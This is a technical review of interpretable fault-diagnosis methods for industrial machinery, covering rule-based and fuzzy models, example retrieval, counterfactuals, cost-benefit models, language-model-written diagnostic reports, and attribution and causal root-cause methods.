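Fan, Qu and He (2026), in *A Hierarchical Semantic Knowledge-Distilled Belief Rule Base for Interpretable Fault Diagnosis*, arrange rules in two levels to reduce the number needed from 729 to 54. In the first level, three sets of nine rules each turn a pair of features into a low, medium or high state for energy, impact or spectrum. In the second, 27 rules turn the three states into a fault label. The researchers wrote the initial rules, then adjusted them using a neural network's outputs. On the Southeast University data, the rules reached 95.8% accuracy for bearings and 96.8% for gearboxes, compared with 97.9% and 99.5% for the network. A support vector machine, a random forest and another fuzzy model were also more accurate than the rules on the bearings.

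In a sample of 25 bearing recordings, Fan and colleagues' rules and network gave different labels for one, but the researchers don't report fidelity over the whole test set. They also trained the intermediate states and rule activations to match a neural reference, and measured how close the match was. The reference came from networks separate from the fault classifier and trained on states defined by feature percentiles, so a close match doesn't show that the rules reflect how the classifier works.

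An example from Fan and colleagues shows that a diagnosis can be traceable without making physical sense. A recording with high energy, low impact and a high spectrum state activated rule 21, which led to the label "healthy" with a belief of 0.99. The label was correct, but they describe the rule as a mapping learned from this data, not a general physical law. A technician would have no independent reason to accept it. Added noise also reduced the accuracy of the gearbox rules, to 83.6% when the noise had a hundredth of the signal's power and to 37.1% when it had a tenth.

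*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) uses 411 rules to turn 13 sensor averages from a simulated aircraft engine into estimates of each component's health, then into damage scores and finally into remaining life. If every level were trained to predict remaining life, a value labelled "compressor damage" could come to represent general ageing. To keep the intermediate values meaningful, the researchers fitted the health estimates to the simulator's true values, froze them, fixed the damage scale and trained only the final levels on remaining life.

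The typical error (root mean square) was 11.5 flight cycles across all fault types. The closest published comparison, a neural network with about 10,600 parameters, had an error of 8.2 cycles, though it used different inputs. A more controlled test of how much accuracy is lost by keeping the model readable changed only the damage layer. When the researchers trained that layer on remaining life, the error on engines with several faults fell from 8.07 to 6.78 cycles.

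The readable layer helped explain the system's worst failure. When Henry and colleagues left isolated fan faults out of the training data, the system's estimates for those faults were too optimistic, with an error of 19.6 cycles. No combination of three sensors had isolated fan wear at cruise, and the damage score rose only part of the way as the engine wore out. An engineer could see from this that the system was missing the fault, but only if they already knew the engine was failing.

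### Similar past cases

Case-based reasoning stores each fault as a list of features, finds the past fault closest to a new reading and reuses its diagnosis. In their 2024 review, Maged and colleagues describe a system built on 143 aero-engine faults that engineers had correctly diagnosed and resolved. Unlike a heat map, cases like these can also include the repair.

Lu, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis*, apply the idea to a neural network. Their network takes an envelope spectrum with frequencies in multiples of the shaft speed. The method has four steps:

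1. Compute a Grad-CAM importance score for each part of the spectrum, for every training sample, and store the scores in a library.
2. Compute the same scores for the new recording.
3. Scale both sets of scores to the same length and measure the distance between them, using only library samples with the label that the network has just predicted.
4. Show the closest few samples as the basis for the prediction.

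One version compares scores over the whole spectrum, and the other compares them only in narrow bands around the predicted fault's characteristic frequency and its next two multiples.

The researchers tested the method on six Paderborn bearings, two healthy and four with damage from accelerated lifetime tests. The network's accuracy was 98.4%, but the training and test data included segments from the same bearings. To test whether the retrieved samples mattered, the researchers ranked the training samples by average closeness to the test samples, removed the closest ones and retrained the network ten times. With 40% removed, accuracy was 93.4% for the whole-spectrum ranking and 92.8% for the fault-band ranking, compared with 98.9% after random removal. With 20% removed, all three accuracies were between 97.8% and 98.6%.

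Retraining is a stronger test than judging the examples by eye, but it tests the ranking as a whole, not the four samples a user would see for one recording. Most of the lost accuracy was on inner-race faults. The ranked removal may have changed the mix of faults and operating conditions, which random removal keeps roughly constant, and that change alone could lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues also didn't compare their method with simply retrieving the most similar spectra, which needs no Grad-CAM.

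For one inner-race recording, the whole-spectrum version retrieved samples in which the network had given little importance to the inner-race frequency, although that frequency was important in the new recording. The fault-band version retrieved better matches by ignoring everything outside the bands an expert would choose, but this means it can't reveal that the network relied on background hum.

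A more serious problem is that the examples shown come only from the predicted class. If the network mistakes an inner-race fault for a healthy bearing, the user sees only healthy bearings as evidence. Showing the closest sample from each class, with its distance, would give the user a chance to notice the mistake. Networks designed to classify by similarity to stored examples can also mislead. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) found that image classifiers of this kind could give several inputs the same explanation but different predictions.

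### The smallest change that would alter the diagnosis

A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, that the model would label differently. For a model f and a recording x, the software looks for the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is, say, "healthy". Suppose the tree above is given a recording whose 107.5 Hz peak is six times the background level and whose 215 Hz peak is eight times. The smallest change that removes the outer-race label is to lower the 107.5 Hz peak to five times the background.

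A counterfactual that lowers a single peak shows how close the recording is to the threshold, but no repair lowers one peak and leaves its multiples unchanged. Replacing the bearing would remove them all. The problem is worse with raw signals, where altering a few scattered readings may be enough to change a network's label. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on predicting failure times, points out that machine variables are physically coupled, so a useful counterfactual has to correspond to an intervention that someone could carry out.

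Newer methods restrict the changes. *IMFACT* (2026) splits a signal into components that oscillate at different rates and swaps whole components instead of single readings. In *GenFacts* (2025), Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues train a generative model to produce realistic alternatives and report an 18.7% gain in plausibility over earlier methods. They tested it on radar gestures and handwriting, where people can easily judge whether an example looks real, but few people could judge that for a vibration signal.

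The clearest industrial use of counterfactual explanations is finding a faulty channel. In one example from *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), one of two normally correlated signals had gone flat. The counterfactual changed that signal, which pointed to a broken sensor. A second example pointed to excessive vibration, but an engineer still had to supply the likely cause, rotor imbalance. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) reports that researchers diagnosing rotating machines have used counterfactuals largely to improve their models, for example by creating extra training data when labels are scarce.

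### When a readable model is worth its errors

If a readable model makes more mistakes than a black box, its explanations have to save enough money to pay for them. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, work out how much. Let f be the cost of an unexpected failure and m the cost of the maintenance that prevents it. Each correct alarm saves f − m and each false alarm wastes m, so a model saves money overall only if

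m/f < precision,

where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. To compare models, they divide each one's saving by that of a perfect model without explanations:

effectiveness = [recall − α (m/f)(recall + FR)] / (1 − m/f).

Recall is the share of failures the model detects, FR is the number of false alarms per actual failure, and α is the fraction of the maintenance cost that remains when an explanation guides the work. A value of 1 matches the perfect model.

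Hughes and colleagues took their first example from published results on engine faults. For one fault, a neural network had a precision of 0.9986 and a linear model 0.647. They calculate that the linear model would break even if its explanations cut maintenance costs by 35.3%. If both models catch every failure, the linear model leads to about 155 maintenance jobs for every 100 failures, and these cost the same as 100 jobs if each is about 35% cheaper.

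Cheaper maintenance may not make up for the additional failures a readable model misses. Researchers simulated 300 components and predictions of their remaining life, with small errors for a black box and larger ones for a readable model. They counted a prediction of under 14 days as an alarm. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, the readable model had to cut maintenance costs by 37% to match the black box. When maintenance cost less than 22% of a failure, even free maintenance couldn't make up for the additional missed failures. At the other extreme, if the ratio of maintenance cost (after any saving) to failure cost exceeds the model's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, false alarms cost more than the prevented failures save. The readable model is worth considering only between these limits, which differ from plant to plant.

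The calculation assumes that every alarm leads to full maintenance. If a cheap inspection comes first, false alarms cost less and the readable model does better. The accuracy gaps in Fan and colleagues' study are much smaller than the gap in the engine example, so a smaller saving might be enough, provided the extra errors are mostly false alarms.

The weak point is α, which Hughes and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They also gave the black box no explanations. If SHAP scores or retrieved cases made the black box's repairs cheaper too, the readable model would have to save more. A plant could estimate α by comparing the cost of similar repairs with and without an explanation, including repairs that followed false alarms.

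## Written explanations from language models

With SHAP scores, heat maps and rules, the technician still has to work out what a result means for the machine. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write a paragraph describing the fault and suggesting what to do. In some systems, a conventional detector makes the diagnosis and the language model only puts it into words. In others, the language model diagnoses the fault itself from a description of the sensor data.

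A language model's explanation is easier to check when a conventional detector makes the diagnosis, because the detector can supply a record of its findings to compare with the text. When the language model makes the diagnosis itself, its text is usually the only account of its reasons.

### Putting a finished diagnosis into words

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes an early system of the first kind, built for a molten sodium loop at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The system's detector, PRO-AID, checks sensor readings against equations for heat and flow. If the two sides of an equation differ by more than noise would cause, at least one sensor or component in that equation is faulty.

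The operators tested the system by adding 10 °C to the output of one thermocouple. About a minute later, five equations no longer balanced, a combination that matched only a fault in that thermocouple. GPT-4 received a list of the sensors, the possible faults and the equations, along with the current results, and named the right thermocouple. When asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, it answered that they would have unbalanced different equations. This is the logic PRO-AID actually used, and GPT-4 could repeat it because PRO-AID works by explicit rules.

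The evidence is four sample answers about a single fault. In one, about a healthy thermocouple, GPT-4 noted that the readings were becoming less consistent but concluded that the sensor was working normally, without explaining why the trend didn't matter.

A neural network has no such rules to pass on, so newer systems build a record of evidence around it. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, from November 2026, does this for a computer-controlled milling machine:

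1. Accelerometers record vibration along three axes during each cutting pass. Software computes 84 features and keeps ten.
2. A recurrent network reads the ten features over seven consecutive passes and labels the tool's wear incipient, normal or severe.
3. The software scores the features by replacing each with its training average, keeps the five with the largest effects and computes their recent trends.
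4. A random forest makes a second prediction. If it disagrees with the network, or the network's confidence is below 85%, the software raises a review flag. Fixed rules then choose an instruction: continue, replace the tool or review now.
5. The language model receives this record and a required report structure. The prompt forbids it to add physical causes. It never sees the vibration signal, looks up no outside knowledge and can't change the instruction.
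6. A script compares every number in the report, and every statement about wear, trends and feature effects, with the record.

The main dataset covers three cutting tools, each used for 315 passes, with wear measured under a microscope after every pass. The network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 98.38%. However, the test windows shared most of their passes with training windows from the same tool. On a tool absent from the training data, the score fell to 55.91%.

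The text was much more reliable than the diagnosis. Of the 552 reports written by the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, 550 matched the record completely, and the script couldn't read the other two. On the same records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made one numerical error and Qwen3.8-Max made none, though Qwen3.8-Max had a few time-outs and produced one unreadable report.

These results depended on both the record and the instructions in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the wear label and its probability, 228 of 349 readable reports invented feature effects or trends. When it contained the whole record but minimal instructions, 126 of 552 reports got the numbers and facts right.

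A report can match the record and still give the wrong diagnosis. On a second dataset, from NASA, all 146 reports matched their records, but 25 of the diagnoses were wrong. The review flag caught 24 of these errors, and 9 of 10 on the main dataset. In the one it missed on the main dataset, the network confidently labelled a normal tool as severe, so the fixed rules would have told the operator to replace it.

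Smaller language models may not follow the instructions as well. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* uses Qwen2.5-7B, which fits on a consumer graphics card, to write reports from DENet's fault label, predicted fault frequency and impact locations. The model copied the numbers correctly in all 200 test reports, but 12% of the reports contained unsupported claims that the long prompt had banned. Some gave a made-up remaining life for the bearing. Adding an example report to the prompt lowered the rate to 10%, and fine-tuning the model on example reports lowered it to 2%.

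The same design can work with field data. *Industrial Tokenization for LLM-Based Health Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that runs diagnosis on a month of wind-farm vibration records, uses fixed rules to summarise the results, and has ChatGPT interpret the summaries. The paper demonstrates the method but does not test the text ChatGPT produced.

### Letting the language model name the fault

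A language model can't read a vibration signal directly, so systems of the second kind have to convert it first. *FD-LLM* (Qaid, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns the signal into strings of text or short summaries. *FR-LLM* (Lai, Wu and colleagues) writes the signal's features into a structured prompt and also has the model predict remaining life. The model in *BearLLM* (2024) takes in features from a vibration network, while the one in *FaultGPT* (2025) reads time-frequency images and writes fault reports.

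Using a language model doesn't guarantee an explanation. *LLM-based Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2024) fine-tunes one as a classifier, and a fault label from such a model is no better explained than a label from any other network. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues asked their models for reasons and describe the output as inherently explainable. The models diagnosed faults best when given summary statistics, and they often failed to adjust their predictions as faults recurred.

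*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed published check of such explanations. It used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measured and 12 adjustable variables. When a statistical detector raises an alarm, software picks the six variables that contribute most to the alarm. The language model's prompt contains a description of the plant and the percentage change in each of these variables. One version also lists 15 possible causes. The model then gives three likely causes and explains how each would produce the changes. The researchers chose which fault to simulate, so they knew the true cause.

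The detector detected 11 of the 15 faults. Given the list of causes, GPT-4o included the right one among its three answers for 7 of the 11, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did so for 9. These scores count an answer as correct if it names a fault with nearly identical symptoms. If only the first answer counts, the scores drop to 4 and 5. Without the list, both models gave a cause related to the true one in 8 cases. Vague answers can easily meet that standard, and GPT-4o's answers included some change in feed composition for 6 of the 11 faults.

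GPT-4o's explanations often had gaps or circular reasoning. One attributed a rise in component B entering the reactor to more B flowing into the reactor. The mistakes in o1-preview's explanations were harder to spot. When the true fault was a fluctuating feed temperature, its explanation gave the cause as a slow loss of reaction activity and described how this would account for the changes in all six variables. None of these variables was a direct measurement of the feed temperature, and Khan and colleagues concluded that the choice of variables had led the model to a different explanation.

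In another case, o1-preview was not given the list of causes. The true fault was a slow change in the reaction, but the model diagnosed a shortage of one ingredient and again explained all six changes. An explanation that covers every symptom in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, especially if the software has already left out the most useful variable.

Later models have been tested on the same simulated plant, but only on the labels they chose. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, a summary of 52 variables and asked them to choose among six conditions. The models were right 64.67% of the time on average, while logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored 83.33%. These results can't show how much models have improved since FaultExplainer, because FaultExplainer's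 test used one recording per fault and allowed three answers.

Kim also tested a mixture of the two designs by adding the classifier's label to the prompt. Average accuracy rose to 77.43%, still below that of the classifier alone. The main problem was that the models often gave wrong answers even when the label was correct. In 140 of the 295 cases where the classifier was right and the model had first been wrong, the model still gave a wrong answer after the label was added. That number rose to 215 when the prompt also included the model's first diagnosis and an instruction to weigh both sources. The size of the gap may not apply elsewhere, because Kim chose a classifier that made enough errors to study. But a plant with a good classifier could lose accuracy by letting a language model override it, and the tool-wear system prevents such overrides.

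The information in the prompt also affects how often a model abandons a correct diagnosis after bad advice. For CWRU bearings, one version of Kim's prompt gave general features of the spectrum. Another gave the theoretical fault frequencies, the heights of the envelope peaks near them and the fault that each would indicate. For one bearing, the peak near the outer-race frequency was 23.5 times the background level. Among cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from both versions, the second version lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer after bad advice by about 25 percentage points on average, although the ordinary signal processing used to prepare it had already done most of the diagnosis.

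Some systems also retrieve knowledge before they answer. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes one that searches a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about parts, symptoms and causes, and adds the closest matches to the prompt. *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis for CNC Through the Integration of Large Language Models* reports that a system of this type beat engineers with two years' experience, though on a benchmark built by its own developers. A technician can look up the retrieved facts, but even a true statement about a symptom may not apply to the machine being diagnosed. *Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* notes that many field installations can't reach online knowledge sources.

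### Whether the text gives the real reasons

Language models write as fluently about bad evidence as about good evidence, so good writing is little indication that an explanation is faithful. Researchers have checked these explanations in very different ways.

| System | What makes the diagnosis | How researchers checked the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium loop, Dave and colleagues | Physical equations | Sample answers for one fault |
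| *BearLLM* | Language model fed by a vibration network | Sample answers |
| Tool-wear system | Recurrent network | Script comparison with the record; ratings by three engineers |
| DENet | Neural network | Search for unsupported claims; ratings by three experts |
| *FaultExplainer*, Khan and colleagues | Language model, after a statistical alarm | Comparison with known causes; researchers' own reading |
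| Seven models, Kim | Language model, with or without a classifier's label | No check of the text; labels compared with known faults |

When a detector makes the diagnosis, the written explanation can be only as faithful as the record it draws on. In one example from the tool-wear study, the network labelled a tool's wear incipient with 55% confidence. The mean vibration along one axis was the strongest evidence against the label, and the mean along another was the strongest evidence for it. The language model relayed such details correctly. But an accelerometer's mean mostly reflects sensor offset and slow drift, and the researchers suspect that the network used it partly to estimate how long the tool had been cutting. An operator who reads about "mean vibration" would reasonably take it as a sign of wear.

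DENet's reports have a similar problem. One report states that the predicted frequency of 74.63 Hz is close to the theoretical 76.32 Hz, which supports a diagnosis of an outer-race fault. This is a useful cross-check, but DENet's classifier doesn't base its label on that frequency.

When the language model makes the diagnosis, its explanation is also generated text rather than a record of the computation that produced the diagnosis. In Kim's study, the models abandoned a correct diagnosis 15 times after a wrong suggestion from the classifier, and in 14 of these cases they adopted the suggestion. A written justification that cited only sensor readings would have left out the real reason for the change. Kim collected no explanations, so it is unknown whether they would have mentioned the suggestion. Researchers could test an explanation by changing a reading it cites and checking whether the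 diagnosis changes, but neither Kim nor Khan and colleagues did this.

A language model can diagnose a fault correctly but explain it poorly. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 attempts by language models to trace failures in software services. The models often found the source without working out how the failure had spread. There is less evidence for industrial machines. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) calls systematic evaluation of diagnostic text an open challenge.

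In the tool-wear study, three engineers with over ten years' experience rated reports on 100 records without knowing how each had been written. On a five-point scale, their confidence in making a replacement decision averaged 2.98 with a basic fill-in template, 3.58 with a better-organised template and 3.92 with the language model. Across all four rating questions, the better-organised template achieved 59–77% of the language model's improvement over the basic one. It also took under a hundredth of a second, while the language model took ten seconds.

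Much of the benefit therefore comes from organising the evidence, which ordinary software can do. In the doctoral thesis *Bridging the Gap*, Amin (2026) uses flowcharts to turn SHAP plots for pumps and a gearbox into sentences, and checks the explanations against engineering knowledge.

The engineers in the tool-wear study didn't know the tools' true condition, so their ratings couldn't reflect whether a report was correct. The experts who rated DENet's reports preferred the fine-tuned model, scoring it 4.50 for technical accuracy and the prompted model 3.54. They liked it partly because it recommended repairs more decisively when the network was confident. This avoids unnecessary inspections if the network is right, but removes a reminder to double-check if the network is confident and wrong. Neither study measured what the raters would have done with the machine.

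## Finding the fault without fault labels

Most of the systems described so far learned from labelled examples of each fault. Where these are scarce, a model can learn how sensor readings relate to each other during normal operation, then estimate what each sensor should read. The difference between the estimate and the actual reading is the residual. The model combines the residuals into one score and raises an alarm when that score exceeds a threshold set on healthy data.

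The alarm comes without a fault label. If software can explain the alarm by dividing its score among the sensors, an engineer can use the highest scores to decide where to start looking for the fault.

### Contribution plots and smearing

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common model of normal behaviour. It finds the few directions in which the readings usually vary together and treats everything outside them as error, or residual. The alarm score is the sum of the squared residuals, and a contribution plot shows each sensor's share as a bar. *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (2018) says these plots are popular because they are simple and need no prior knowledge of the process.

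Suppose three sensors normally rise and fall together by equal amounts, so the normal direction is p = (1, 1, 1)/√3. A fault adds f to the first sensor, giving a deviation of x = (f, 0, 0). PCA estimates the normal part of this as (f/3, f/3, f/3), which leaves the residuals

x − p(pᵀx) = (2f/3, −f/3, −f/3).

Their squares are in the ratio 4:1:1, so the two healthy sensors receive a third of the total error. Engineers call this smearing.

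The faulty sensor still ranks first in this example, but not always. If the first sensor normally moves three times as far as each of the other two, the normal direction is (3, 1, 1)/√11, and the same fault leaves residuals of 2f/11, −3f/11 and −3f/11. Each healthy sensor's bar is then more than twice as tall as the faulty sensor's. Scaling the sensors to equal variance corrects the ranking here, but not in every similar case.

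Reconstruction-based contributions (RBC) reduce the problem by measuring how much of the error would disappear if one sensor's reading were freely corrected. With a single normal direction, the score for sensor i is r_i²/(1 − p_i²), where r_i is its residual. In the second example, correcting the first sensor removes all the error, while correcting either of the others removes only 45%. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) explains that, when exactly one sensor is faulty, RBC guarantees that no healthy sensor outscores it. Ordinary contributions don't guarantee this.

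But RBC doesn't remove smearing. In the first example, its scores are still in the ratio 4:1:1. In a 15-variable simulation in *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020), RBC found the faulty variable but also gave high scores to four others. Faults that disturb several sensors are even harder to isolate, because correcting any one sensor may not restore normality. *ABIGX* (2023) therefore searches for the combination of variables whose correction would.

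### Correcting readings until they look normal

Newer detectors often replace PCA with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on healthy data reconstructs unusual readings poorly. ARCANA, an attribution method first developed for wind turbines, searches for a small correction b that would make the readings x look normal again. It minimises

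(1 − α) ½‖x + b − AE(x + b)‖² + α‖b‖₁,

where AE is the autoencoder's reconstruction and α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term adds up the sizes of the corrections, which favours changing only a few sensors. The sensors with the largest corrections are the suspects. According to the survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), the wind-turbine study found that ARCANA could pick out sensors that fitted a known fault even when the reconstruction error did not.

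Penalising large corrections can also lead a method to pick the wrong sensors. In the second PCA example, lowering the faulty sensor's reading by f would restore the normal pattern, but so would raising each of the two healthy sensors' readings by f/3. Correcting the healthy sensors takes a smaller total correction, 2f/3, so a method that minimises the total would pick them. The 2020 paper *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* also notes that penalties of this kind can't fully remove smearing.

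Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, tried ARCANA on field data that included a pump failure. They collected readings every ten minutes from 93 substations, which pass heat from a district network to buildings. Their detector counts up for each abnormal reading and down for each normal one, so a brief disturbance doesn't cause an alert. The version they considered best flagged 60% of 55 faults before a customer complained, by an average of 3.9 days.

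In that test, 92% of the alerts were correct. The test had about as many faults as normal periods, so the share would be lower in practice, where faults are rarer. The researchers also tuned the detector on the same events, which may have inflated the results.

In two of three worked examples, the variable ARCANA ranked highest was either the cause of the fault or a direct effect of it. In one, somebody had left a hot-water controller in night mode, and ARCANA ranked the temperature setpoint highest. The setpoint had dropped to 10 °C, which caused the fault. In the other, the top-ranked variable was the flow, which kept falling to nearly zero because a pressure regulator had failed.

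The explanation of the pump failure was less clear. A pump meant to fill a storage tank with hot water was working badly, and 55% of the importance went to the temperature at the top of the tank. A control valve's setpoint received 15% and the flow 12%. The tank was cold because the pump wasn't filling it, and the controller had probably opened the valve to compensate. A heating engineer could trace this back to the pump, but a less experienced person might start by replacing the temperature sensor. Roelofs and colleagues don't report how often the top-ranked variable led to the faulty part across all the detected faults.

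### Unknown faults in a circuit breaker

High-voltage circuit breakers are switches that interrupt current in a power grid. Utilities often replace them after several decades, although many still work. In *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to monitor these breakers without labelled faults. They recorded 340 opening operations of one breaker in a laboratory, with no current flowing. Three accelerometers on the spring drive and a microphone one metre away took 100,000 readings a second.

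The researchers changed the spring's tension and thinned the oil in the damper, the part that slows the mechanism down. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert the first half second of each operation into spectrograms, and train an autoencoder on the healthy operations only.
2. Raise an alarm if the average reconstruction error exceeds the healthy mean by three standard deviations.
3. Sort the operations into groups with k-means clustering, using the 80 numbers to which the autoencoder compresses each one.
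4. Train a small classifier to reproduce the groups, then use integrated gradients to score the parts of the spectrogram that place an operation in its group. The baseline is the average healthy spectrogram.

The detector caught 98.2% of the 280 faulty operations. The study gives no false-alarm rate, and the 60 healthy operations appear to have been used for training, so it is unclear how often the detector would flag new healthy operations as faulty. This could matter in a substation, because healthy operations recorded on two different days formed two visible subgroups.

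The clustering, rather than the explanations, separated the faults. The table shows how closely the five groups matched the real conditions.

| Condition | Operations | Placed in the matching group |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 60 | 60 |
| Thin damper oil | 60 | 59 |
| Spring tension at 110% | 96 | 96 |
| Spring tension at 90% | 65 | 58 |
| Spring tension at 90% and thin damper oil | 59 | 53 |

The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance, was 0.917. However, k-means requires the user to set the number of groups. The researchers chose five from the shape of the data, and an engineer who does not know the faults might choose differently. A second clustering method, which does not require this number, put nearly all the loose-spring operations into one group regardless of the oil and scored 0.802. None of the methods separated the two grades of thin oil.

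Hsu and colleagues made the explanations readable by reducing each attribution map to a grid of four frequency bands and five 100-millisecond intervals. The grids for the two loose-spring groups looked alike, which correctly suggested that the faults were related. For thin oil alone, the grid highlighted high frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds, where an additional burst of vibration appeared.

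The method still relied on experts to name the fault. To link a highlighted band at 200 milliseconds to the damper, an expert has to know what the mechanism is doing at that moment. The study didn't test whether experts could make this link, and the researchers already knew the true faults when they interpreted the grids.

It is also unclear how much integrated gradients added, because subtracting the healthy spectrogram from the faulty one already showed the additional burst and the similarity between the loose-spring groups. The researchers did show that blanking the highest-scored parts of the spectrogram changed the classifier's output more than blanking random parts. This is evidence that the map explains the grouping, but a technician also needs to know which component to open. The method has not been tested on other breakers.

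### Attributions compared with known causes

Researchers can check attributions against a known cause in the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant from the FaultExplainer study, because they choose the cause of each fault. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) uses this simulation to compare SHAP with integrated gradients. The study's recurrent network was trained on fault labels, so it doesn't test label-free diagnosis, but the attributions were likewise used to locate the fault.

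The two methods mostly agreed. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, both gave their three highest scores to the reactor temperature, the cooling-water valve and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor. When the supply of ingredient A failed, both pointed to the valve that controls it.

The network detected random variation in a feed stream's composition with 99% accuracy, but SHAP and integrated gradients gave different explanations for the diagnosis. SHAP ranked the compressor's power and the separator's cooling-water temperature highest, while integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling-water temperature and valve highest. Neither method ranked a composition measurement near the top, although the plant has several.

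Integrated gradients gave higher scores than SHAP did to the measured amounts of ingredients A and C, which were part of the fault. Gravanis and colleagues still suggest that SHAP may be more informative here because its top variables deviated further from normal, and they reason that the control system absorbs deviations far from the cause. But a large deviation is weak evidence that a variable is close to the cause.

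A score over many faults gives a better comparison than a few examples. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports such a score for a set of deliberate attacks on a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators. The score is the share of the true causes that appeared among each method's top three variables. Kernel SHAP scored 0.055 on this test, no better than picking three variables at random, which would score 0.059 on average.

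Mishra and colleagues blame the unrealistic combinations of readings that SHAP creates. Their method finds the three normal periods in which the other sensors behaved most like they do now. It then replaces the suspect sensor's current readings with its readings from those periods and measures how far the alarm score falls. Its top-three score was 0.537, compared with 0.393 for a version of SHAP designed for time series. The improvement held for five kinds of detector, but even the best version missed over 40% of the causes.

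### Why the most abnormal sensor may be far from the cause

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can point to a symptom instead of the fault. An alarm model measures how unusual the readings are, and a fault can make distant readings more unusual than those at its source. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a leaking pipe that disturbs the readings of several healthy sensors. There may be no sensor at the leak itself.

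A small deviation at the source can also become a larger one downstream, so that ranking components by abnormality picks the wrong one (Pham, 2026, *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*). Pham's evidence comes from computer services, but the same thing happens when a slightly worn pump leaves a tank cold.

Controllers also make the fault harder to locate. If a reactor's cooling water becomes too warm, the controller opens the cooling valve further and may bring the reactor back to its normal temperature. The valve's position is then the most abnormal variable, even though the valve is working properly.

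### Adding the structure of the plant

Telling causes from symptoms requires knowing which variables influence which. Engineers can draw these influences as a graph, or software can estimate the graph from data. Li and Groth (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that a graph of correlations may contain spurious links, and that two connected pieces of equipment don't necessarily affect each other. Some systems combine a graph with older methods. *Root-KGD* (2024), for instance, combines RBC scores with a knowledge graph of the plant.

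*MATERO-RCA* (Tao, Huang and Xiao, 2026) starts from a given causal graph and considers only variables upstream of the alarm. It learns from normal data how each variable responds to the ones that drive it. It then looks for a small set of variables whose recorded histories, if changed, would clear the alarm and make the responses normal again. Like ARCANA, it searches for a correction, but it can also propagate the correction along the graph to every variable affected by the ones it changes.

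One test used normal recordings from a real machine, faults produced on a test setup with real hardware, and a graph drawn by experts. The variable the system ranked first was a true root cause in every event, compared with 87.2% of events for BARO, a method that ranks variables by how abnormal they are. Across this and four simulated datasets, the system averaged 96.0% and BARO 39.2%. RCG, an earlier causal method, averaged 92.1%, so most of the advantage over ranking by abnormality isn't specific to this system.

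These results depend on an accurate graph, and the simulated datasets came with the correct one. Tao and colleagues name two sources of failure, errors in the graph and faults that spread in ways not seen in the normal data. In seven events of the second kind, the system still found the true causes but also included a neighbouring variable.

Results are weaker without an expert's graph. In the water-treatment comparison by Mishra and colleagues, four methods designed to find root causes, most of them causal, scored between 0 and 0.29 for their top three variables. One of them, CIRCA, scored 0 there but ranked a true cause first in 78.3% of events on Tao and colleagues' machine data, where it had an expert's graph. The graph is probably part of the reason, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to it alone.

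Ozgunay and colleagues also estimate the graph from data, linking one sensor to another if the first sensor's past readings help predict the second's future readings. They treat the abnormal sensors as symptoms and search for the smallest sets of broken links that could account for all of them. To rank these sets, they retrain a neural network on data from after the fault and measure how much its attention to each link changes. The retraining requires a fault that lasts long enough to provide training data.

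For a sticking cooling-water valve in the Tennessee Eastman process, the top-ranked link ran from the cooling-water flow to the reactor temperature. Its attention changed by 0.34, compared with 0.15 for the next candidates. This points an engineer to the cooling system more precisely than a list of three abnormal sensors would. The result for a change in a feed stream was harder to use because it consisted of three links, and the strongest ran from the separator pressure, well downstream, back to the feed.

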